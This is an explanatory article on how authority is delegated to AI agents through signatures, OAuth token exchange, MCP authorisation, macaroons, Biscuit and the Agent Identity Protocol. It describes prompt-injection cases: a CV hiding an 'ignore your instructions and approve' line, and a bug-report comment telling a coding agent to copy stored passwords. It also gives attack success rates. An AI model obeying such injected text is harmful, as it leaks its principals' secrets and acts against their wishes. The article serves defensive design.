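# Delegating authority to AI agents with cryptographic keys, threshold signing and repository permissions

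## How authority is given to software

An AI agent is software, driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. Agents now submit code, buy goods and call other services, and those services must decide whether to accept requests that no human typed. They usually decide by checking a credential, which is any key, token or password they accept as proof of authority.

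A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a company's billing code. The code is in a repository on a forge, a service such as GitHub that hosts code and enforces rules on who may change it. The agent has to read the repository, push a branch (upload a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code until somebody merges it) and call a commercial testing service that charges for each run. The developer's login allows all three. An agent given that login could do the job, but it could also delete the repository, read the company's other projects and run up whatever bill the account allows. Keys, signed tokens and approval rules are ways to give the agent less authority than the login carries.

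### Keys and signatures

A key pair is two numbers that a program generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The holder can use the private key to compute a signature over a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the data. A successful check shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly that data. Changing one character of the data makes the check fail.

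A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key to sign the message. It doesn't show whose key it is, so a trusted party has to attest that the public key belongs to a particular agent. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, treat an attested key pair as the simplest form of identity an agent can have. An eavesdropper can also copy an old signature and send it again. To check that the agent holds the key now, a verifier sends a fresh random string and asks the agent to sign it, a procedure called challenge-response. A signature also doesn't show why the key was used, since it verifies equally well whether it came from a faithful agent, a misled agent or a thief with a copy of the key.

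These methods all assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no schemes and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and both companies are bringing forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

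It is not public whether the weakened schemes include signatures in everyday use. The US National Security Agency did tell operators of sensitive government systems that week to inventory the digital signatures they depend on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Newer schemes need testing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affects no production system. Forgery matters for delegation because a forger could write new grants of authority at will, and limits inside a grant would be no defence because the forger would write those too.

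### Lists, tokens and thieves

After a service identifies a key, it must still determine what the key's holder is allowed to do. The permissions for the bug fix might look like this. The right-hand column is for a sub-agent, which is an agent that does part of another agent's task on its behalf.

| | Developer | Coding agent | Test-writing sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing repository | read, write, delete | read, push branches | read |
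| Testing service | unlimited runs | 20 runs | 5 runs |
| Customer database | read | nothing | nothing |

An access list is a row of this table, kept by the service that guards the resource. When the agent tries to push, the forge identifies the agent and looks up its entry. A capability token comes from a column. It is a credential that the agent carries, and it states what its holder may do and to which resource. The service checks the token's signature and reads the limits from its text. Subramanian and Sengupta draw the same contrast between rows and columns. They favour tokens for agents because the column view copes better with agents that may exist only briefly and that pass work to one another. The advantage of a list is that the owner can delete an entry and the next request fails, whereas a token already in circulation keeps working until it expires or the service is told to refuse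 it.

Tokens can also be stolen. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so if the coding agent copies one into a public comment, every reader can push branches. The remedy is to bind the token to a key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies one way to do this for OAuth, the standard by which people let one application act for them at another service. The client, here the agent's program, generates a key pair and signs a short proof when it first asks for a token, and the issuing server ties the token to the public key. Every later request must carry a new proof, which is a signature over the request type, the address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the token. The receiving service refuses the request if the signature fails or the key is not the one tied to the token. A thief who copies only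 the token cannot use it, provided the private key cannot leave the client.

In its standard form, the proof does not cover the body of the request, so it would tie the agent's key to an order placed with the testing service but not to the number of runs ordered. Fett and colleagues point out that malicious code running inside a browser-based client can use the signing key without stealing it, and that there is most likely no feasible defence against this at the level where their mechanism works. An agent that has started to follow an attacker's wishes poses much the same problem, because the attacker can simply have the agent use the key. Fett and colleagues add that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide whether to grant access.

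### Limits, chains and names

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, such as reading the billing repository and pushing branches to it. Its expiry is the time when it stops working automatically. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, lets the server state the lifetime in seconds, so a value of 1800 gives the agent half an hour. Revocation is the withdrawal of authority before expiry, as when the developer notices after five minutes that the agent is editing the wrong project and cancels its token.

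Attenuation is the rule that whoever delegates authority passes on no more than they hold, and usually less. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator authorises a flight-booking agent to hold tickets worth up to $1,500. These grants form a delegation chain, which runs from the principal (here, the traveller) to the agent that finally acts. The service at the end of the chain can check every grant and refuse if any is broader than the one before it. Sums of money are easy to compare, but permissions of different kinds are harder, since nobody can say in general whether the right to comment anywhere is narrower than the right to edit one file. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the test depends on the domain.

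Some actions should require more than one signature. A threshold, or k-of-n, rule makes an action valid only when at least k of n named key holders sign it. For example, the company might require two of its three maintainers to sign before the agent's branch is merged into the main code. The service can count separate signatures, or the key holders can combine theirs mathematically into one.

All these limits must be translated into a form a machine can check, and much gets lost in the process. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, note that a credential may record a class of permitted actions but leave out the purposes and conditions the principal had in mind. Zhou and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field. A user allows an agent to send one particular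 summary to Alice. The system records this correctly as a policy, but then issues the agent a credential that permits it to send any mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service correctly finds the credential genuine and in scope, and delivers a message the user never allowed.

The credential also determines whose name is recorded. Jones and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. Under impersonation, the agent receives a credential that identifies the developer, and the forge cannot tell the two apart. The credential may still be narrow and short-lived, which limits the risk, but the log will attribute the agent's actions to the developer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies the developer as the party whose rights are being used and the agent as the party acting. The standard has a field for the acting party, which can also hold a chain of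 actors, but issuing servers are not required to fill it in. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal from April 2026, McGuinness observes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token formats or to classify what kind of entity an actor is.

### Deputies that can be confused

A program can stay within its permissions and still serve the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system allowed a compiler, a program that translates code, to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission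 to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to act for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. Instead of a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability that both identified the file and carried the right to write to it. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no such capability to give the compiler.

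Language models bring the problem back in a form that is harder to fix. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in what an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Attackers once did something similar to databases by typing commands into web forms, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the flaw completely.

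In the bug-fix example, a stranger could comment on the bug report and tell the agent to copy the company's stored passwords into the new branch. The agent is allowed to read the repository and push branches, so every check passes. Hardy's remedy only partly helps. It stops the stranger from exploiting rights that the agent was never given for the task, but an agent with several capabilities still chooses among them by reading text, including the stranger's comment.

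The success rate of prompt injection attacks depends heavily on the setting. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even 2% is a lot when an attacker can keep trying with almost no effort. In 129 browser scenarios the rate was zero with two additional layers of defence around the model and 3.7% without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it covers. The experiments in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put coding agents in charge of robot arms and hid instructions in emails, vendor updates and the output of device drivers. Those attacks succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time across five combinations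 of model and reasoning effort, several of them using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests used different models and tasks, so the figures do not contradict each other, but a low rate measured in a browser is a poor guide to what an agent will do elsewhere.

David C advises assuming that attempts to deceive a model will sometimes succeed, and using ordinary code outside the model to limit what a deceived system can do. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is sound, but it can block useful work. Bug reports often come from strangers, and an agent that lost its right to push code when it opened one could not fix the bug.

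### Programs that choose their own steps

An engineer authorising a conventional program can read its code, list the calls it makes and grant permission for only those calls. An agent assembles its steps as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with observations. Zhou and Zhang see three difficulties in this.

The developer grants authority before the agent's plan is complete. Halfway through, the agent may discover that the fault lies in a library in another repository. If the grant covers only the billing code, the work stops there, but a grant that covers every possible discovery would give the agent nearly as much access as the developer's login. The permissions an agent needs also depend on the plan it chooses. It could run its tests on the developer's machine or send the code to an outside service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose code. Limiting the agent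 to the permissions its plan requires doesn't help if the plan itself is needlessly intrusive.

Information the agent finds during a task may also influence its decisions, but it cannot authorise them. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, getting Alice's address from a trusted directory settles a choice within the existing grant, while following a document's instruction to copy in Bob would require a new permission. Both the address and the instruction reach the model as text, so to keep them apart the system has to track where each piece of information came from and which decisions its source may influence. Restricting the format of an answer is not enough, because a bare "yes" when asked whether a draft is ready for release can send confidential data out of the company.

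The last difficulty comes from concurrent work and delayed effects. A sub-agent can continue its part after the agent above it has changed the plan. The coding agent might also order a test run, lose the connection before any reply arrives, and order the run again. Both orders are within scope, and the developer may pay twice. Revoking the token then blocks a third order but does not show whether the first went through.

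## Adding agents to existing login and consent systems

Many of the services an agent might call already let people give software limited access to their accounts. When a calendar app requests access to someone's appointments, the screen listing the requested permissions is usually part of OAuth. "Log in with" buttons generally rely on OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that tells a site who the user is. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both to agents, so that any service an agent contacts can verify that it is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed.

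People often give AI agents their passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as common, both for personal accounts and at work. South and colleagues make a similar complaint about Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser. Operator kept the user's logins as browser cookies, so the user had little means of limiting or withdrawing its access, or of checking afterwards what it had done.

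### The ordinary consent flow

OAuth involves four parties. In the bug-fix example, the developer has the access, the agent's program is the client that wants some of it, and the forge is the resource server that guards the code. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and it may belong to the forge or to the company's own login system. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's standard sequence for a user who delegates to an agent:

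1. The agent's program sends the developer's browser to the authorisation server with a request that names the scopes it wants, such as reading the billing repository and pushing branches.
2. The developer logs in there, reads the request and approves it. The agent never sees the password.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent's program with a short authorisation code.
4. The program sends the code directly to the server, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
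5. The program attaches the token to every request it makes to the forge, which checks the token and its scopes before doing anything.

The code travels through the browser, where other software might intercept it, so current versions of OAuth add a step called PKCE. The program generates a secret at the start and sends the server only a hash of it, then sends the secret itself when it redeems the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire, so the agent can keep working while the developer is away.

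OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed statement about who logged in. The login service that issues it is called an OpenID Provider.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority is passed on only once, from one client to one service. The first assumption fails when a coding agent needs a new permission when nobody is available to approve it, and the second fails when the agent delegates testing to a sub-agent.

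### Three linked tokens

South and colleagues leave the user's ID token as it is and add two more. The agent-ID token contains at least a unique identifier for the agent, and can also list the agent's capabilities, known limitations and relationships to other systems. The delegation token records what the user authorises the agent to do and until when. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash, so nobody can attach the delegation to a different agent.

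To set this up, the developer logs in to the OpenID Provider, registers the agent there and issues the delegation token. An agent vendor could do the registration in the background. When the agent tries to push a branch, the forge has to check that the user's ID token is valid, that the agent-ID token was properly issued, and that the delegation token refers to exactly those two tokens. It also has to check the delegation token's signature and expiry, and whether its scope covers the push. The delegation token can include an address for checking whether the user has revoked it, but a forge that skips this check could accept a revoked token.

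The paper is inconsistent about who signs the delegation token. In its main description the user signs it, but in a later passage on identifiers the OpenID Provider issues it. Most people who click "log in with" have no signing key of their own, so the second version would be easier to deploy. It would also be weaker evidence of the user's approval, because the provider's signature proves only that the provider recorded an approval, and a compromised provider could record one that never happened. Signing with a key on the user's own device would avoid this weakness, although malware on the device could still misuse the key.

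South and colleagues illustrate the agent-ID token with a telemedicine portal. A physician's agent logs in with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can. The agent can only read text, so it misses a specialist's recorded video and recommends a diagnosis without it. If the agent had presented a token listing its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video. This works only if the token describes the agent accurately, which a signature can't guarantee because it shows only who vouched for the description.

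The delegation token may also carry a summary of the agent's goal, such as "fix the rounding error in invoices". A service can use this summary to direct the agent to the right page, but a forge can't reliably tell whether a particular push serves that goal. The forge can enforce only the scope, so the extra tokens don't protect against the stranger's comment on the bug report.

### Recording who acts for whom

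The proposal needs a way to pass authority on to sub-agents. OAuth has had one since January 2020, in the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues. The coding agent sends the authorisation server the token it holds, called the subject token. It can add a credential for the sub-agent, called the actor token, and say which service and which scopes the new token should cover. If the server agrees, it issues a token that might look like this:

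```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "forge",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "billing:read",
  "sub": "developer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-writing-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields name the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, noon UTC on 5 December 2026). The top-level "sub" (subject) is the developer, whose rights are being used. The outer "act" (actor) is the sub-agent now making the request. The "act" nested inside it is the coding agent, which held the authority before. Each further delegation adds an outer layer, so the first agent in the chain is the most deeply nested.

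The forge can log all three names, but it may use only two of them to decide whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions on the top-level fields and the current actor, and describe earlier actors as "informational only". If the company discovers that an attacker controls the coding agent, the forge can't, under the standard, refuse the sub-agent's token because the coding agent appears inside it. The company has to act earlier, by making the authorisation server refuse the coding agent's token requests.

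The nested fields also contain only identities. Scope and expiry appear once, at the top level, and apply to the current token. This token shows the forge that the work passed through the coding agent, but not whether the coding agent was itself allowed to read the billing repository. The standard also doesn't require the server to make each new token narrower than the last. Jones and colleagues mention narrowing as one use of an exchange and leave the policy to whoever runs the server. They do provide a "may_act" field, which specifies in advance who is allowed to become the actor, and the server can check it before approving an exchange.

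They also warn against letting programs exchange tokens without identifying themselves, since a thief could then convert one stolen token into others.

In the usual signed form, only the authorisation server signs the example token. Its signature is good evidence that the server accepted this account of who was acting for whom. Neither agent has signed anything, so if the server was wrong about the chain, the token will be wrong too. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the 2020 standard gives no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over successive exchanges. Their June draft defines six profiles, which differ, among other things, in how much of the chain each service can see.

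### How far adoption has gone

The ordinary consent flow has spread to agents much faster than the extra tokens have. The best example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes MCP as the leading protocol of its kind and says its first design had no authentication. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect.

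The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, and build on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth. Authorisation is still optional. Tools that communicate with the agent through a local process take their credentials from the surrounding system instead of using these rules. When an agent contacts a protected tool server over the web without a token, the server refuses the request and directs the agent to the right authorisation server. The agent then goes through the consent flow and states which tool server the token is for. That server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass them along. Without this rule, a malicious tool server could collect tokens from agents and try them on other services.

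The July revision also addresses a weakness that South described the previous October. MCP had let any program register itself with an authorisation server automatically, which produced large numbers of clients that nobody could trace to a developer or company. The protocol now discourages automatic registration in favour of clients publishing a description of themselves at a web address they control. If an authorisation response names its issuer, clients must also check that name against the one they expected. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and says none is new to OAuth.

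MCP has not adopted the distinctive parts of South and colleagues' proposal. Its core authorisation rules don't use the "act" field or require an agent-ID token or a delegation token. They also cover access only as far as the tool server. If that server has to log in to a forge, MCP doesn't specify how, and in 2025 South found that developers often wrote their own solutions.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on the missing pieces. Of the drafts covered here, the one by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along. An IETF working group has adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced the original. Their July version treats an agent as a program with its own short-lived credentials and forbids giving the language model access to them, so that an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. It also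 doesn't count a click on "allow" in the agent's own window as authorisation until the authorisation server has turned it into a grant. For each event, the logs must identify the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the action, the decision and any later withdrawal.

Proposals also differ on which token field should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id", which ordinary OAuth tokens already use for the requesting program. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation uses "act" or "azp". An investigator comparing logs from two services would need to know which convention each followed. The April draft by McGuinness is an attempt to settle this, and its first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines several OAuth extensions, including records of user consent and delegation over several hops.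 Kumar (2026), in *DAAP*, specifies narrowed delegation through token exchange. All of these are drafts, which anyone may submit and which lapse after six months unless somebody renews them. In April, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically.

NIST says organisations should build on the standards they already have. In an August post, it calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them, and for short-lived tokens restricted to a particular service. NIST expects consumer services to have the most trouble, because a shop can't easily tell an agent from a customer if the customer has given the agent a password.

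The post is non-binding advice. NIST's cybersecurity centre began the project in February with a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked basic questions such as how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, there were over 600 formal responses. The centre is still collecting comments.

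### Choosing the scopes

These mechanisms enforce whatever scopes the agent has, so it matters who picks them. In MCP, the tool server mostly does. When the server refuses a request, it should list the scopes the request needs, and the agent then asks for those. If it lists none, the agent asks for every scope in the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the basic ones.

An agent that needs more permissions later goes through what MCP calls step-up authorisation. The server names the scopes required for the new operation, and the agent requests those together with all the scopes it had requested before. Its tokens therefore tend to gain scopes during a task. If the coding agent needs write access once, its next token will normally include write access too, and the procedure has no step for giving it back. The agent combines the scopes because it would otherwise lose permissions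 it still needs and have to ask again. NIST compares frequent requests to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one, and warns that such requests teach people to click "allow" without reading.

A tool server receives the agent's request for an operation, but usually not the task behind it. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which limits what it may touch ("read this folder"). They recommend building on resource scoping, because ordinary software can keep a folder read-only even when someone has deceived the model. To connect the two, they suggest that the user describe the limits in plain language, a model translate them into formal rules, and the user review the result. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in the directories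 for "project Alpha" but not in the financial folders. The model lists the matching directories and adds a ban on one called "financials2023".

South and colleagues acknowledge that this translation could fail. The model may mistranslate, the user may overlook the mistake, and an attacker may target the translation with a prompt injection. Rules that were once correct may also become wrong when someone adds a folder. The researchers leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work.

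*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to choose tools and working folders for sub-agents. In one case, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justified a reported boundary change. It divided the work among image, survey and legal analysts. The trained model gave them considerably narrower access than the untrained version, and the task still succeeded. This is encouraging, but a single episode can't show how often such a model withholds something a sub-agent needs.

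*Beyond OAuth* (2026) sets limits on the individual values in each call, such as the account number and amount of a transfer. It tests its system, PAuth, on a version of AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with added calls unrelated to the assigned task. PAuth never blocks a call without alerting the user. Instructions like "pay the bill in this file" are harder to handle because the amount is unknown until somebody opens the file. The agent can look it up before submitting the task, or the system may have to interrupt the user later. Finer limits can therefore bring back the interruptions that broader scopes were meant to avoid.

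Even well-chosen scopes leave gaps. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares broad permissions with permissions fitted to the task in 96 scheduled runs of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on AgentDojo tasks. Some runs included injected instructions. The results are limited evidence that narrow scopes contain an attack. The model never reached the injected text in a refund task and never completed a rent adjustment. Two estimates have wide 95% intervals, 25.0 to 91.7 and 8.3 to 66.7 percentage points. The researchers wrote the scopes themselves, so the experiment tests enforcement and provides little evidence about whether a model could have chosen them.

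In an earlier pilot for the same work, an agent made a legitimate payment twice. Both payments were in scope because the scope specified the action and the resource but not the number of payments. To prevent this, or the coding agent's duplicate test order, the service would have to keep a record of what the agent had already done.

### The cost of a central issuer

The main objection to building on OAuth is that only the authorisation server can narrow a token. If the coding agent wants to give fifty sub-agents access to one repository each, it has to make fifty requests, and if the server is down, none of the sub-agents can start. Some other token formats let the holder add restrictions without contacting a server. OAuth also requires every organisation in the chain to have an authorisation server or access to somebody else's.

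South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, replies that a central issuer gives an organisation one place to set policy and makes revocation simpler, but adds some delay. The delay probably matters little to agents that spend seconds or minutes on each step. Dependence on the server is more serious, but a company whose staff already log in through a central system has accepted that risk for nearly everything else. A central issuer lets the company's security team ban an agent from a repository with one rule and see every grant in one log.

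A central server can immediately refuse to issue new tokens, but many services will accept existing ones until they expire, because they check the signature and expiry themselves without contacting the issuer. Jones and colleagues say that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them, so cancelling the coding agent's token doesn't by default cancel the sub-agent's. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in their worked example lasts one minute. Alternatively, services can check every token with the issuer, which speeds up revocation but makes them more dependent on the server.

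The objection is much stronger between organisations. Suppose the testing service has its own authorisation server. In the procedure Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the agent exchanges its token at the company's server for a signed grant, then exchanges the grant at the testing service's server for a token that works there. The second server has to trust grants from the first. South and colleagues' design for agents from different companies needs similar arrangements, because each agent checks the other's credentials with the other's provider, and the providers have to recognise each other. A company can set this up with its regular suppliers, but an agent that discovers a new supplier halfway through a task has no such arrangement to rely on. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation acknowledges that OAuth may fall short across organisations and when the user is absent.

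Smaller organisations could use another company's server instead of running their own. South and colleagues suggest that the companies that sell the models could act as OpenID Providers for their customers' agents. The system would then spread quickly, but those companies would see which services each customer's agents use. A provider can give an agent a different pseudonym at each service to stop the services from combining their records, but the provider still knows all the pseudonyms. South and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss Verifiable Credentials, a standard for signed statements that an agent can present without going through a single provider. These are better for privacy, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, including token renewal and revocation.

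## Capability tokens that agents can narrow and pass on

In OAuth, the authorisation server narrows tokens. Under the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, anyone who holds a token, including an agent, can add limits to it and pass it on without contacting a server. The service that finally receives the token can check the whole delegation chain. AIP relies on an older token format called Biscuit, which took its main idea from an earlier format called macaroons.

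### Macaroons

A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service accepts a request only if every caveat holds. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues presented the design in *Macaroons* at a security conference in February 2014. The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key, or work out the key from the string.

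```
sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

K is a root key that only the service holds, and id is an identifier, such as a random number, that the service uses to look up that key. Each signature serves as the key for the next one. The token contains the identifier, the caveats and the last signature, but not the earlier ones.

Suppose the forge gives the coding agent a macaroon with the caveat "repository = billing". The agent holds sig_1. To make a read-only version for its test-writing sub-agent, it computes HMAC(sig_1, "operation = read"), which gives sig_2, and sends the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and sig_2. The sub-agent can add a third caveat in the same way. If it deletes "operation = read" from the text, it needs sig_1 to make the token valid, and it can't get sig_1 from sig_2. The forge recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the signature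 it received, and then tests each caveat against the request. The restriction holds only if the coding agent keeps its own token private, because a sub-agent that finds the broader token in a shared log can use that one instead.

A caveat can also require confirmation from another service, for example that a certain user is logged in there. The holder asks that service for a second macaroon, called a discharge, and presents both together. The forge doesn't need a direct relationship with the other service. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using such caveats for audits, virus scans and checks that a token is still valid.

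Checking a macaroon requires K, which is a weakness because anyone who has K can compute sig_0 and so create a token with no caveats. This is harmless when the forge checks tokens for its own repositories, since it controls those anyway. But if a company shares K with ten internal services so that they can all check tokens, any of the ten can create tokens that work at the other nine. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and outline a variant with public keys that avoids it.

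Another answer is to keep the root keys in one place. Fly.io, a cloud hosting company that describes itself as the internet's largest user of macaroons, keeps them in a deliberately simple service of about 5,000 lines of code. Its other systems send tokens to this service to be checked. Fly.io's *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) reports that over 98% of checks don't require a request to the service, because a system that has verified one macaroon can verify any narrower macaroon derived from it. Fly.io still relies on a central service for verification, although holders can narrow tokens offline.

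Fly.io's customers hardly ever narrow their tokens, but its own software does so routinely. For example, it locks a token to one machine, so that an intruder on a physical server gets only the tokens used on that server. This is mildly encouraging for agents, which are software too. However, Fly.io's programs follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, whereas an agent would have to work out what each sub-agent needs.

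### Replacing the shared secret

Clever Cloud, another hosting company, wanted to pass a customer's request through a series of internal services. With an ordinary signed token, every service received all the rights attached to the request. With macaroons, each service could narrow the token before passing it on, but would also need the root key to check it. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes its solution, a token that any holder can narrow and anyone with the public key can check.

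The first release combined all the signatures into one. The current version uses a chain, which Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* documents. It works like this:

1. The issuer writes the first block, generates a new key pair, and uses its root private key to sign the block together with the new public key.
2. The issuer gives the coding agent the block and the new private key.
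3. To narrow the token, the coding agent writes a second block and generates another key pair. It signs the second block and the newest public key with the private key it received.
4. It gives the sub-agent both blocks and the newest private key, and keeps the earlier private key to itself.

A service checks the first block with the issuer's public key. That block contains the public key for checking the second, and so on. The token must also come with the private key that matches the public key in its last block, or a final signature made with that private key. To use the token without its second block, the sub-agent would need the private key that the coding agent kept. Ten services can now check tokens but not create them, because the issuer's public key can't be used for signing.

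The blocks contain facts and checks written in a version of Datalog, a logic language. In the Eclipse Foundation's example, the first block grants the right to read and write one file, read a second and write a third. A holder then appends a block containing a check that permits only reading the first file, so the service refuses requests to write to that file or read the second. The added block increases the token from 249 to 385 bytes.

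Narrowing in Biscuit therefore depends on both signatures and evaluation rules. The signatures ensure cryptographically that nobody can remove a check without the necessary key. The evaluation rules ensure that an additional check can't give the holder more rights, because every check in every block must pass and the service takes the token's basic rights from the first block only. These rules aren't enforced cryptographically, so they work only if the service's software applies them correctly.

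Fly.io's *API Tokens* (2021) warns that developers can easily design macaroon caveats that accidentally widen authority. For instance, if a service looks up permissions by user ID, a caveat that supplies a different ID might give the token's holder the other user's rights.

### What AIP adds

Biscuit defines a token format, but it doesn't specify how to find out which agent a key belongs to or where to put the token in a request to a tool. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) specifies both for ordinary web requests, MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that agents use to assign tasks to one another. The paper cites a 2025 scan by Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication.

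AIP identifies a long-lived agent by an address under its owner's internet domain, where the owner publishes the agent's public keys. A sub-agent that exists for a few minutes can use its public key as its name instead. AIP uses a short signed token for a single delegation step. For longer chains, it uses Biscuit, with three kinds of block.

The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, called the authority block. It contains the permitted tools, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each agent that passes the work on adds a delegation block with its own name, the recipient's name, the new limits and a written reason for delegating. A service must refuse the token if the reason is blank, but a one-word reason satisfies the rule.

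When the work is finished, the last agent may add a completion block with the outcome, the cost and a hash of the result. Anyone can detect later changes to the block, but the information in it may have been false from the start. The delegating agent or an outside auditor can check the result and add a signature, though AIP doesn't require this.

### A chain with numbers

Suppose the developer gives the coding agent a $500 budget and three tools, for reading the repository, pushing branches and running tests. The coding agent gives a testing agent $100 and the test tool. The testing agent then tries to give a helper $200 and the right to push. AIP states budgets in whole cents because Biscuit's logic language doesn't support decimal fractions.

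| Block | Added by | Tools | Budget ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, authority | developer | read, push, test | 50,000 cents |
| 1, delegation | coding agent | test | 10,000 cents |
| 2, delegation | testing agent | test, push | 20,000 cents |

The helper presents this token to the forge and asks to push a branch. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026) sets out seven steps for checking such a token. The forge first checks the signatures, which are all valid because the testing agent had the right key to add a block. It then confirms that the key behind block 0 belongs to the developer and that two delegations are within the limit of three. Next it compares each block with the one before. Block 1 passes because "test" is on the developer's list and 10,000 is less than 50,000. Block 2 fails because "push" is not on block 1's list, so the forge refuses the whole token. If the testing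 agent had asked only for more money, the forge would still have refused, because 20,000 exceeds block 1's 10,000.

The push would fail even without this comparison, because each block also contains a check that the requested tool is on that block's list, and "test" is the only tool on all three lists. Removing block 1 wouldn't help the testing agent either, since it doesn't have the key that the coding agent used.

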